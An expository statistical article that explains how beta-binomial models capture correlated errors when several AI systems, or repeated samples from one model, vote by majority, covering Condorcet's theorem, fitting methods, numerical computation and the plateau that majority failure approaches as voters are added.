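# Beta-binomial models of shared error and the probability that a majority of AI systems is wrong at once

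## Majority voting and the assumption of independent errors

Developers often put one question to several AI systems and keep the answer that most of them give. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that panels of language models increasingly do fact checking, code review and the grading of other models' output. A related technique, self-consistency, draws many answers from a single model and returns the most common one. Both methods assume that correct votes will outnumber wrong ones. How often this assumption fails depends on how accurate the voters are and on whether they make mistakes on the same questions. The beta-binomial model accounts for shared mistakes by giving each question its own hidden error rate. It is easiest to understand as a correction to an older, simpler calculation in which voters share mistakes only by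 chance.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

A *voter* is one system, or one sampled answer from a system, whose output counts in the vote. An *item* is one question or case given to all the voters. A voter's *error indicator* on an item is 1 if the voter is wrong and 0 if it is right. The number of voters, N, is odd so that a two-way vote cannot tie. *Majority failure* occurs when more than half of the N error indicators for an item equal 1.

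Suppose that every voter errs with the same probability μ, and that errors are independent, meaning that news of one voter's mistake leaves the chances of the others unchanged. The number of wrong voters then follows a binomial distribution, and

P(majority failure) = Σ C(N, k) μᵏ (1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N voters are wrong. Take μ = 0.2 and three voters. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.096, all three are wrong with probability 0.008, and the sum is 0.104, about half the error of a single voter. Five voters bring the figure down to 0.058 and eleven to 0.012. With 101 voters it is about 10⁻¹¹, which for any practical purpose is never.

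The general result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785. Condorcet wanted to give citizens some assurance that juries and electorates decided correctly, according to Swetz and Barnett in *Mathematical Treasures*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern version, which states that if voters are correct independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, then the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters N, for odd N, and converges to 1.

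When μ is below one half, the majority's accuracy rises with panel size because each added pair of voters is more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. Two extra votes change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both new voters go against it. If errors are independent, corrections are more frequent than reversals by a factor of (1 − μ)/μ, which is 4 at μ = 0.2. Going from three voters to five, corrections have probability 0.061 and reversals 0.015, so the probability of a wrong majority falls from 0.104 to 0.058. When μ is above one half, the factor is below 1 and each added pair makes the majority less accurate.

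### Why errors coincide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters who never communicate are not necessarily statistically independent, because votes that don't influence each other can still have common causes. Jurors, for example, hear the same witness, reason with the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, that is some evidence that the witness was misleading, which raises the probability that the others got it wrong too.

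AI systems can make errors for many of the same reasons, even when no model copies another. Their training data overlap, their developers use similar methods, and they all receive the same badly worded questions. Some questions are also hard for every system.

People who apply Condorcet's theorem often know that its assumption of independent errors fails. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classifies speakers in city council meetings, takes the majority vote of three classifiers built on one multimodal language model. It cites Condorcet as the motivation but acknowledges that the three are not independent. The vote still reached 87.7% accuracy, higher than any of the three alone. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were shared with neither of the others, and a majority vote can correct those.

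On a benchmark of Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes the shortfall to correlated errors. That is probably part of the explanation, but a panel with many weak members can trail its best member even when errors are independent. A user would also have to know beforehand which model was best. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a study of how voters influence one another, notes that correlated errors can erode the advantage of a majority or reverse it. Predicting which will happen requires a measure of how strongly errors are correlated.

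### Correlation and the hidden coin

The usual measure is the correlation between two voters' error indicators. For two voters with the same mean error μ it is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ)).

Independent voters are both wrong with probability μ², so ρ is 0. Voters who always fail on the same items have ρ = 1.

Such a correlation can arise when some items are harder than others. Suppose voters err independently on any given item, each with probability 0.1 on 80% of items and 0.6 on the other 20%. On a randomly chosen item, a voter errs with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, the same mean error as before. Two voters are both wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.08, twice the 0.04 expected if their errors were independent across all items, so ρ = (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.25.

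The tosses are independent once the coin is known, so all the correlation comes from the coin. The coin is a *latent variable*, meaning that it is not observed. Here the latent variable is the *latent error rate* θ, the probability that a randomly chosen voter errs on a given item. The distribution of θ across items is the *mixing distribution* G.

The majority of three such voters is wrong on 15.2% of items, compared with 10.4% if their errors were independent. With eleven voters, the majority is wrong on 15.1% of items, compared with 1.2% under independence. The eight extra voters barely change the failure rate because they make a wrong majority less likely on items with the good coin but more likely on items with the bad coin, and the two effects nearly cancel. A later section, on the plateau above zero, covers what happens as the panel keeps growing.

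This picture is more general than it looks. Voters are *exchangeable* if relabelling them leaves their joint error probabilities unchanged, so that only the number of wrong votes matters and never whose votes they are. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, work with repeated answers from one model and invoke de Finetti's theorem: any exchangeable sequence of 0/1 outcomes that could go on forever behaves as if nature first drew θ from some G and then tossed a θ-weighted coin for each voter. The correlation then has a compact form,

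ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ)).

In the two-coin example, Var(θ) is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, which again gives ρ = 0.25. Bay and Yearick write this in terms of successes, but swapping right and wrong for both voters does not change the correlation. The correlation ρ cannot be negative for such voters, because a variance cannot be negative. The beta-binomial model adds only the assumption that G is a beta distribution.

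An assumption like this is needed because neither μ nor ρ determines the majority-failure rate. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compare two sets of questions on which 14 advisers have the same average accuracy of 0.7 and ties are broken by a fair coin toss. The majority is right 93.8% of the time if accuracy is 0.7 on every question, but only 76.5% of the time if accuracy is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the other half. Putting a benchmark average into the binomial formula can therefore greatly overestimate how often the majority is right.

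Correlation can even make a majority more accurate. In another example from Sasahara and colleagues, three advisers are all correct with probability 0.5, exactly two are correct with probability 0.3, and all are wrong with probability 0.2. Each is right 70% of the time and ρ is about 0.52, yet the majority is right with probability 0.80, against 0.784 under independence. The majority does better because this panel never has exactly two advisers wrong, so it loses only when all three are. No coin with a hidden bias could produce this panel, since any coin that sometimes yields two correct votes out of three will sometimes yield just one. The three votes are exchangeable, but they could not be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence, so de Finetti's theorem does not apply to them.

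### Four events that are easy to confuse

Discussions of shared error describe several different events as the models "failing together". The table distinguishes these events using an example with five voters and a correct answer A.

| Votes | Majority wrong? | All wrong? | All wrong voters give the same answer? | Most common answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B | no | no | yes | no |
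| A, A, B, C, D | yes | no | no | no |
| A, A, B, B, B | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B, B, C, D, E | yes | yes | no | yes |

The share of items on which every voter is wrong, the *all-wrong rate*, can be far below the majority-failure rate. For eleven independent voters with μ = 0.2, it is 0.2¹¹, or about 2 in 100 million, while the majority fails on 1.2% of items. The gap is smaller in real panels. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the Colombian law questions, while the vote was wrong on 15.7%. *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well language models judge plausibility, found that a majority of its six better judges was wrong on 15 of 30 items, and that all eleven of its judge configurations were wrong on 5. Thirty items is a small sample, but using the all-wrong rate to measure the panel's risk of majority failure would understate it by a factor of three.

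Whether the wrong voters agree with each other is a separate matter, and it only arises when there are at least two wrong answers to choose from. On the Colombian questions, models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the same tendency within single models, with eight answers to each problem. If n of the answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index

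Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers a,

is the probability that two wrong answers picked at random coincide. For two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, the index lay between 0.10 and 0.38 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems and between 0.59 and 0.65 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Turning the reasoning mode on raised it in all ten comparisons. One of the multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, offers ten options. Wrong answers spread evenly over the nine wrong ones would coincide about 11% of the time, and Althoubi found 59% to 77%. Guessing at random does not look like that; a particular wrong option attracts the model.

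This agreement determines whether the most common answer is wrong, and so whether a system that returns the plurality choice fails. In the second row of the table, three of the five voters are wrong, but they give different answers, so the correct answer wins with 40% of the vote. The same can happen in a large panel. If voters choose independently, each picking the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2, the probability that a majority is wrong approaches certainty as the panel grows, because each voter is wrong 60% of the time. Yet the plurality choice converges to the correct answer, according to a theorem by List and Goodin that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The theorem requires only that the correct answer be more likely than each wrong one.

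With a single correct answer and odd N, the rate of majority failure is an upper limit on the rate at which the plurality choice is wrong. The two rates are equal when there are only two possible answers, and close when wrong voters mostly agree. The limit does not hold if an item has several acceptable answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that with up to ℓ correct answers, a plurality vote can be wrong once a fraction 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes is wrong. For example, a wrong answer with 34 votes beats two correct answers with 33 votes each.

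### Several models, or one model several times

The binomial formula is exact when a fixed model answers the same item repeatedly, with the same prompt and sampling settings and no memory of earlier answers. Its answers to that item are then independent, and each is wrong with the item's own probability θ. Sasahara and colleagues make this point and add that it may no longer hold if the prompt, model version or serving conditions change. Across a whole benchmark, the same answers are correlated because θ varies from item to item, as the two coins illustrate. On a yes-or-no item where θ exceeds one half, drawing more answers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same effect for items with many possible answers, where extra samples reinforce the wrong vote whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong.

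A panel of different models does not fit the framework as well, because the models have unequal accuracies. Relabelling them changes the joint probabilities, so they are not exchangeable. Adding a much weaker model can make the majority less reliable even if that model's errors are independent of the others'. One way to restore exchangeability is to treat the panel as a random draw from a large pool of models, in which case θ is the fraction of the pool that gets the item wrong.

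A single θ per item records what share of the pool fails on that item, but not which models tend to fail together. It therefore cannot show whether two models failed together because the item is hard for everybody or because they share a blind spot that other models lack. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tries to separate these causes for a panel of language-model judges. It groups the items by how much the panel disagreed on them, then simulates 10,000 independent votes of the panel on each item from each judge's own pattern of errors within the group. It compares the simulated majority with the real one, and any remaining gap is dependence that difficulty does not explain.

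## The beta-binomial model and how to compute majority failure

The beta-binomial model describes a panel's answers to an item in two steps. First, the item receives a latent error rate θ, drawn from a beta distribution. Each of the N voters then errs with probability θ, independently of the others. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to predict the accuracy of a vote among repeated answers, and traces the model to a 1948 paper by J. G. Skellam. A later section covers the model's first use for redundant computer programs.

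As before, θ is the share of a large pool of systems that gets an item wrong or, when one model answers repeatedly, that model's error rate on the item. The votes on one item give only a rough idea of its θ, since two errors among five voters are compatible with a θ of 0.2 or 0.6. Votes on many items can still show how θ varies from item to item.

### Mean and correlation

The beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and the density

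f(θ) = θᵅ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β), for θ between 0 and 1.

The beta function B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. It satisfies Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for every positive integer n, and Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x) for every positive x.

Beta(1, 4), for example, has density 4(1 − θ)³, since B(1, 4) = 0! × 3!/4! = 1/4. The density is highest at θ = 0 and falls as θ increases. Half of the items have θ below 0.16. On the hardest 1% of items, more than 68% of the pool errs.

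The mean error μ is the average of θ over items. Multiplying the density by θ has the same effect as raising the first parameter by one, so

μ = B(α + 1, β)/B(α, β) = α/(α + β).

Two voters are both wrong with probability E[θ²], the average of θ². Multiplying by θ once more gives

P(both wrong) = μ × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1).

The last factor is the probability that a second voter errs when the first has erred. It equals μ + (1 − μ)/(α + β + 1), so one error always makes another more likely. Putting this into the definition of the error correlation leaves

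ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

Bay and Yearick derive the same formula from the variance of the beta distribution. The ratio of α to β determines the mean, and their sum alone determines the correlation. For Beta(1, 4), μ = 1/5 and ρ = 1/6, so if one voter is wrong, the probability that another is wrong rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

In practice an analyst usually has estimates of μ and ρ and wants the parameters. Since α + β = (1 − ρ)/ρ,

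α = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With μ = 0.2 and ρ = 1/6, the sum is 5, which splits into α = 1 and β = 4.

### The probability of a wrong majority

Let K be the number of wrong voters on an item. For a known θ it follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over θ gives

P(K = k) = C(N, k) ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ f(θ) dθ = C(N, k) B(k + α, N − k + β)/B(α, β).

The integral has a simple answer because the binomial and beta terms combine into another power of θ times a power of 1 − θ, and the beta function is the integral of exactly such a product. Majority failure is the sum of the upper half of these probabilities:

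P(majority failure) = Σ C(N, k) B(k + α, N − k + β)/B(α, β), summed over k from m = (N + 1)/2 to N.

For Beta(1, 4) and three voters, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors are 20/35, 10/35, 4/35 and 1/35. The majority is wrong with probability 5/35 = 1/7.

With these parameters the whole sum reduces to a single fraction,

P(majority failure) = C(N, m)/C(N + 4, m),

and a short argument shows why. Pick four random numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest of them exceeds t with probability (1 − t)⁴, which means that it has the Beta(1, 4) distribution and can play the part of θ. Now give each voter a random number as well, and count the voter as wrong if that number falls below θ. At least m voters are wrong exactly when the m lowest of all N + 4 numbers belong to voters. Every set of m numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, there are C(N + 4, m) such sets, and C(N, m) of them contain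 voters only.

| Voters | Majority failure, Beta(1, 4) | Majority failure, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 5/42 = 0.119 | 0.058 |
| 11 | 6/65 = 0.092 | 0.012 |
| 101 | 0.066 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

A single voter is wrong 20% of the time in both columns. The binomial formula understates the risk of majority failure by about a quarter with three voters, and it understates it by a factor of eight with eleven. Under Beta(1, 4), going from 11 voters to 101 reduces that risk by less than a third. The next section derives the level where the decline stops.

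The all-wrong rate is the last term of the sum, B(α + N, β)/B(α, β). Bay and Yearick derive the same expression, with right and wrong exchanged, for the chance that none of a model's attempts succeeds. Under Beta(1, 4), all eleven voters are wrong on one item in 1,365, compared with about 2 in 100 million for independent voters with the same average error rate.

### How the shape depends on α and β

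The table shows how the correlation, the model's second parameter, affects the probability of each number of errors among five voters when the mean error is held at 0.2.

| Distribution of θ | ρ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.2 | 0 | 0.328 | 0.410 | 0.205 | 0.051 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.058 |
| Beta(4, 16) | 0.05 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.192 | 0.064 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.078 |
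| Beta(1, 4) | 0.17 | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.613 | 0.128 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.179 |

As ρ rises, the panel is more often unanimously right and more often unanimously wrong. When α and β both exceed 1, the density of θ has a single hump, which narrows around μ as the parameters grow. When α is at most 1 and β is larger than 1, the density falls steadily as θ increases from zero. When both are below 1, the density is U-shaped, and most items are either easy or hard for nearly every voter. At a mean error of 0.2, the hump disappears once ρ reaches 1/6, and the U shape appears once ρ passes 4/9. Above ρ = 1/2, the density is U-shaped whatever the mean, because α + β is less than 1.

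Correlations that high do occur. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured values from 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated judgements by the same model. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) compares the number of correct votes in panels of language-model judges with the binomial prediction on two datasets. The observed counts cluster near none correct and all correct, while the binomial has one peak in between.

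### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn gives the same probabilities. The urn starts with α red balls and β green balls. Each voter in turn draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. A red ball stands for a wrong vote and a green ball for a right one.

For Beta(1, 4), the urn starts with one red ball and four green ones. The first voter is wrong with probability 1/5. If that happens, the urn then holds two red balls out of six, so the second voter is wrong with probability 2/6, the 1/3 found above. The sequence wrong, wrong, right has probability 1/5 × 2/6 × 4/7 = 8/210. The other two orders of these votes have the same probability because they only rearrange the numerators. Three errors in a row have probability 1/5 × 2/6 × 3/7 = 6/210. The probability that at least two of the three voters are wrong is therefore (3 × 8 + 6)/210 = 1/7, as before.

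In the urn, each vote changes the odds for the next, as if voters copied each other. Berg (1996), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting*, uses it this way to study contagion within a group. Braha and de Aguiar (2024), in *Emergence of Collective Accuracy in Socially Connected Networks*, describe a copying process that leads to the same distribution. Some voters in their model always choose the correct option and others always choose the incorrect one. The rest, the free voters, repeatedly adopt the current choice of a randomly selected member of the group. If everyone is connected to everyone else, the number of free voters who hold the correct view eventually follows a beta-binomial distribution whose parameters are the numbers of fixed voters on the two sides.

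Hidden difficulty and copying can therefore produce identical vote counts, so a good beta-binomial fit is no evidence about which of them caused the errors to coincide. To tell them apart in a panel whose members see each other's answers before voting, the analyst needs an experiment that hides those answers.

### A numerically stable calculation

Computing the formula directly fails for large panels because Γ(x) overflows in double-precision arithmetic once x exceeds about 171.6. Working with logarithms avoids the overflow, and most numerical libraries have a function for ln Γ(x).

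1. Set m = (N + 1)/2.
2. For each k from m to N, compute ℓₖ = ln Γ(N + 1) − ln Γ(k + 1) − ln Γ(N − k + 1) + ln Γ(k + α) + ln Γ(N − k + β) − ln Γ(N + α + β) + ln Γ(α + β) − ln Γ(α) − ln Γ(β).
3. Let M be the largest of the ℓₖ.
4. Return exp(M) × Σ exp(ℓₖ − M).

Subtracting M makes the largest term in the sum equal to 1, so the terms cannot all round to zero. With α = 1 and β = 4, a correct program returns 1/7 for three voters and 5/42 for five.

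A recurrence saves most of the calls to the log-gamma function. Tripathi, Gupta and Gurland (1994), in *Estimation of Parameters in the Beta Binomial Model*, give the ratio of successive probabilities as

P(K = k + 1)/P(K = k) = (N − k)(α + k)/((k + 1)(N + β − k − 1)).

A program can compute ℓₘ once and obtain each later term by adding the logarithm of this ratio.

Very small correlations cause a different difficulty. As ρ approaches 0, α and β become enormous, and the formula subtracts huge numbers that are almost equal. At α = 10¹², ln Γ(α) is about 2.7 × 10¹³, and neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size lie 0.004 apart, so the result loses nearly all its accuracy. Atwood, in *Estimators for the Truncated Beta-Binomial Distribution*, uses a form without gamma functions. Writing φ = 1/(α + β) = ρ/(1 − ρ),

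P(K = k) = C(N, k) × Π(μ + rφ) × Π(1 − μ + rφ) / Π(1 + rφ),

where r runs from 0 to k − 1 in the first product, to N − k − 1 in the second and to N − 1 in the third. This is the urn again, with every number of balls divided by α + β. Setting φ = 0 gives the binomial distribution exactly, with no special treatment. At the other extreme, ρ = 1, all voters agree on every item and majority failure equals μ. Zhang and Martinez keep their fitting program away from both ends by restricting ρ to between 0.01 and 0.99.

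### Fitting the model to a table of results

Fitting the model requires a table with one row per item and one column per voter, where 1 marks a wrong answer and 0 a right one. If a developer plans to use the same panel that is in the table, the share of rows in which the majority is wrong estimates the panel's failure rate without a model. A fitted model is useful for estimating the failure rate at panel sizes that nobody has tested.

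The *method of moments* chooses the parameters that reproduce the observed mean error and the observed share of voter pairs who are both wrong. With n items and kᵢ wrong voters on item i,

μ̂ = Σ kᵢ/(nN), q̂ = Σ kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)/(nN(N − 1)) and ρ̂ = (q̂ − μ̂²)/(μ̂(1 − μ̂)),

where q̂ is the share of pairs. The inverse formulas then give α and β.

Suppose five systems answer 126 items, and 56 items have no errors, 35 have one, 20 have two, 10 have three, 4 have four and 1 has five. There are 126 errors among 630 votes, so μ̂ = 0.2. Each item has ten pairs of voters. Both members are wrong in 20 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 1 × 10 = 84 of the 1,260 pairs, so q̂ = 1/15 and ρ̂ = (1/15 − 0.04)/0.16 = 1/6. The fitted distribution is Beta(1, 4), which predicts exactly these counts for 126 items.

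*Maximum likelihood* instead uses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. These values maximise Σ nₖ ln P(K = k), where nₖ is the number of items with k errors. If some voters skipped some items, the calculation uses each item's own number of voters. There is no closed formula for the maximum, so a computer has to search for it. The Fortran code of Smith and Burkardt does this with an algorithm Smith published in 1983. The moment estimates are a good starting point, but Atwood also recommends starting from scattered values, because nobody had proved that the likelihood has only one peak.

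The two methods perform similarly. Tripathi and colleagues calculated the large-sample efficiency of the moment estimates relative to maximum likelihood for correlations from 0.09 to 0.85. It was at least 92% with five voters and at least 82% with ten. This measure combines the precision of two parameters, so about 10% more items would make up for the worst case. Yu and colleagues found the two sets of estimates comparable on 100 questions. They also used moments to fit the beta-binomial to four answers per question on half of a set of school mathematics problems, then predicted the majority vote among 32 answers on the other half. For three models, the predictions were off by 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 for the binomial.

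Tripathi and colleagues' results are a reason not to match the mean error and the all-wrong rate, even though an analyst who worries mostly about the whole panel failing might prefer to. With ten voters who are each right 90% of the time and a correlation of 0.23, that method has an efficiency of 5%. Unlike pairs of errors, which are common, unanimous failures are too rare to determine the correlation.

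These methods assume that the analyst knows which answers are wrong. Zhang and Martinez fit the model without an answer key. In their setting, a judge accepts or rejects each item, and they use one beta-binomial for good items, which deserve acceptance, and another for bad items, with the same ρ in both. They prove that four ratings per item are necessary to recover the parameters and that five are enough for almost all parameter values, provided the judge accepts good items more often than bad ones. With an answer key, the moment formula works with two voters.

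With either method, the analyst should compare the fitted counts with the observed ones before relying on the upper tail. The model's two parameters can match the mean and correlation of almost any table and still give the wrong number of items on which three or four of five voters fail. Atwood suggests calculating a standardised residual for each k, which is the difference between the observed and expected counts divided by √(nP(1 − P)), where P is the fitted probability of k errors. Large residuals, or a run of residuals with the same sign in the upper half of the range of k, show that the beta shape is wrong.

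### Intervals and small samples

The *bootstrap* is a simple way to get confidence intervals. It draws n rows from the table at random with replacement, refits the model, and recomputes majority failure for the chosen panel size. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% interval. Rows must stay whole because the votes within a row are correlated. In the example, the 630 votes determine μ only as precisely as 378 independent votes would, because correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (N − 1)ρ = 5/3. Related items, such as repeated runs of one question, should also be resampled together, as Yu and colleagues do.

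This interval covers sampling error in the items, for a fixed set of voters. A claim about other systems from the same pool is also subject to sampling error in the choice of systems, and five systems provide very little information about the size of that error.

Yu and colleagues used 500 resamples to measure how precisely the correlation can be estimated from different numbers of questions, with four answers to each. With 25 questions, the standard deviation was about 21% of the estimate for all three models. With 50 it was at most 14%, and they recommend 50 as a minimum. They wanted to choose a sensible number of answers, and a rough estimate is enough for that. Calculating the probability of a wrong majority requires a more precise estimate, because that probability depends on the few hardest questions.

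In the 126-item example, only one item was missed by all five systems, and a random sample of 126 items would contain no such item 37% of the time. Deleting that item lowers the estimated correlation from 0.167 to 0.139. Predicted majority failure falls from 0.119 to 0.105 for five voters and from 0.092 to 0.076 for eleven, a drop of 18% for the larger panel.

Estimates from real benchmarks are similarly uncertain. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026), all 15 models in a panel failed on 16 of 480 items in one set and on 6 of 200 in another. The 95% intervals for the all-wrong rate are 1.9% to 5.4% and 1.1% to 6.4%, respectively.

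Bootstrap intervals can't fully make up for a small table, because resampling never produces a kind of item that the table lacks. Atwood simulated samples of 10 and 30 observations for a related problem, the simultaneous failure of machine components, in which cases with no failures go unrecorded. Neither the method of moments nor maximum likelihood was consistently better. Intervals from the jackknife, a resampling method that leaves out one observation at a time, were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but the actual rate was often much lower.

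### Voters with unequal accuracies

Both fitting methods use only the number of wrong voters on each item, not which voters were wrong. Suppose five voters err independently, four with an error rate of 0.1 and one with an error rate of 0.6. Their mean error rate is 0.2, but the probability that two different voters are both wrong, averaged over all pairs, is 0.03, which is less than 0.2² = 0.04. The moment formula therefore gives ρ̂ = −0.06, even though the voters' errors are independent.

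The negative value is correct for the total number of errors in this panel, because the total varies less than a binomial with μ = 0.2 would. But the beta-binomial model cannot reproduce a negative correlation. The closest it can come is the binomial, which gives a majority-failure probability of 0.058, while the true value is 0.033.

When voters with unequal error rates also share errors, the moment formula understates the sharing because it subtracts V/(N − 1) from the average covariance between voters, where V is the variance of their error rates. This subtraction shrinks as the panel grows, so an analyst who fits the model to five very unequal systems and extrapolates to fifty will tend to underestimate the risk of majority failure.

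One check on the pooled estimate is to compute the correlation separately for each pair of voters, using each voter's own error rate, and average the results. Yu and colleagues found that this average agreed with the pooled estimate to within 0.004 when all answers came from the same prompt, and to within 0.06 when eight different prompts gave the voters different accuracies. A large gap suggests that the voters differ too much in accuracy for the simple model. Accuracy probably varies more across models from different developers than across prompts for one model, so the gap could be larger for a mixed panel.

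A more thorough remedy gives each voter its own parameter. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, starts from a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. It then adds a beta-binomial component for variation that ability and difficulty don't explain. This component markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks tested, the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. With this approach, the probability of majority failure no longer depends on only two numbers, so the analyst has to calculate it for the particular voters on the panel.

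## Why majority failure levels off as voters are added

When θ follows Beta(1, 4), a panel of 11 voters has a wrong majority on 9.2% of items and a panel of 101 on 6.6%. No panel, however large, gets below 6.25%, because adding voters averages out chance variation in who errs on an item but doesn't make the item easier.

### The limit

Take one item with latent error rate θ. Its voters err independently, so by the law of large numbers the share of wrong voters approaches θ as N grows. If θ is below 1/2, the probability of a wrong majority goes to 0, and if θ is above 1/2, it goes to 1. At exactly 1/2 it equals 1/2 for every odd N, because right and wrong votes are then equally likely. Majority failure is the average of these probabilities over items. They all lie between 0 and 1, so the limit of the average is the average of the limits:

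P(majority failure) → P(θ > 1/2) + ½ P(θ = 1/2).

As voters are added, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches a limit called the *plateau*. Apart from ties, the plateau is the share of items that most of the pool gets wrong, and this holds for any mixing distribution G. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) states the same result for accuracy.

A beta distribution puts no probability on any single point, so its plateau is 1 − I(1/2; α, β). Here I(x; α, β) is the regularized incomplete beta function, the probability that a Beta(α, β) variable is at most x, and most statistical libraries include it. For Beta(1, 4), the probability that θ exceeds t is (1 − t)⁴, so the plateau is 1/16. The closed formula from the previous section agrees. Writing out its binomial coefficients and cancelling leaves

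P(majority failure) = (1/16) × (N + 5)(N + 7) / ((N + 2)(N + 4)),

which is 1/5 for one voter, 1/7 for three, and tends to 1/16.

Every beta distribution puts some probability on values of θ above 1/2, so the beta-binomial model always predicts a positive plateau. Correlation between errors isn't enough to produce one. If θ is 0 on half of the items and 0.4 on the other half, then μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, but the majority of a large enough panel is right on practically every item. The two-coin example from the first section, with θ = 0.1 on 80% of items and 0.6 on the rest, has the same μ and ρ but a plateau of 0.2.

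The two-coin panel gets worse after a point. Its majority fails on 14.3% of items with five voters, 15.1% with eleven and about 19.6% with 101, and in the limit it does no better than a single voter. An identity that Liu uses shows why. Going from N voters to N + 2 changes majority failure by

C(N, m) × E[(θ(1 − θ))ᵐ (2θ − 1)], with m = (N + 1)/2.

Adding voters reduces majority failure on easy items and increases it on hard ones. Both effects shrink as m grows, most slowly for items with θ near 1/2. The power term is 0.09ᵐ for the good coin and 0.24ᵐ for the bad coin, so the bad coin's losses eventually exceed the good coin's gains. Liu constructs five populations in which a single vote is wrong 25% of the time, and their majority failure rates level off at values ranging from 0 to 1/3.

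### What an infinite population of voters assumes

De Finetti's theorem, from the first section, implies that an infinite sequence of exchangeable voters behaves like tosses of a coin with a hidden bias θ. Lopes (2013) also states the converse in *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles*, that independent tosses of a coin with a random bias are always exchangeable.

Suppose M exchangeable voters answer an item and S of them are wrong. Given S, every arrangement of the wrong votes is equally likely, so the votes of a panel of N are a random sample without replacement from the M votes. Each draw slightly changes the share of wrong votes among those left, so the panel's votes are not quite independent. As M grows with N fixed, this dependence vanishes, and the votes behave like independent tosses of a coin with bias S/M. The distribution of S/M across items approaches G.

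The assumption of an endless supply of voters is nearly true for repeated answers from one fixed model, since a developer can always draw another sample, but not for a panel of different models. If only 15 suitable models exist, the largest possible panel contains all 15, and it fails on exactly the items that eight or more of them get wrong. A plateau fitted to those 15 is an extrapolation to models that nobody has built, on the assumption that they will resemble the existing ones as further draws from the same pool would. New models that a developer picks because they err differently come from a different pool, with a different G.

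A table of results reveals little about the plateau, however many items it has, unless one assumes a shape for G. Liu proves that J votes per item are enough to determine majority failure for every odd panel size up to J. For larger panels, two populations can have different rates of majority failure even if they produce the same distribution of error counts. One of the five populations has θ = 0.49 on 51% of items and θ = 0 on the rest. Changing 0.49 to 0.51, and the share of such items to 49%, leaves the single-voter error rate at 25%. With eleven voters, the majority is wrong on 24.1% of items in the first population and 25.8% in the second, but the plateaus are 0 and 49%.

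### How fast majority failure approaches the plateau

The closed formula for Beta(1, 4) came from assigning each voter a random number and counting the voter as wrong if that number falls below θ. The same method also gives the speed at which the probability of majority failure approaches its limit for any smooth density g of θ. The majority is wrong exactly when the median U of the N voters' numbers falls below θ. This median has a Beta(m, m) distribution, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4(N + 2)).

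Writing G(t) for the probability that θ is at most t, majority failure equals 1 − E[G(U)]. For large N the median stays close to 1/2, so G can be replaced by its Taylor expansion there:

G(U) ≈ G(1/2) + g(1/2)(U − 1/2) + ½ g′(1/2)(U − 1/2)².

The middle term averages to zero, and the last averages to g′(1/2)/(8(N + 2)). Therefore

P(majority failure) ≈ P(θ > 1/2) − g′(1/2)/(8N),

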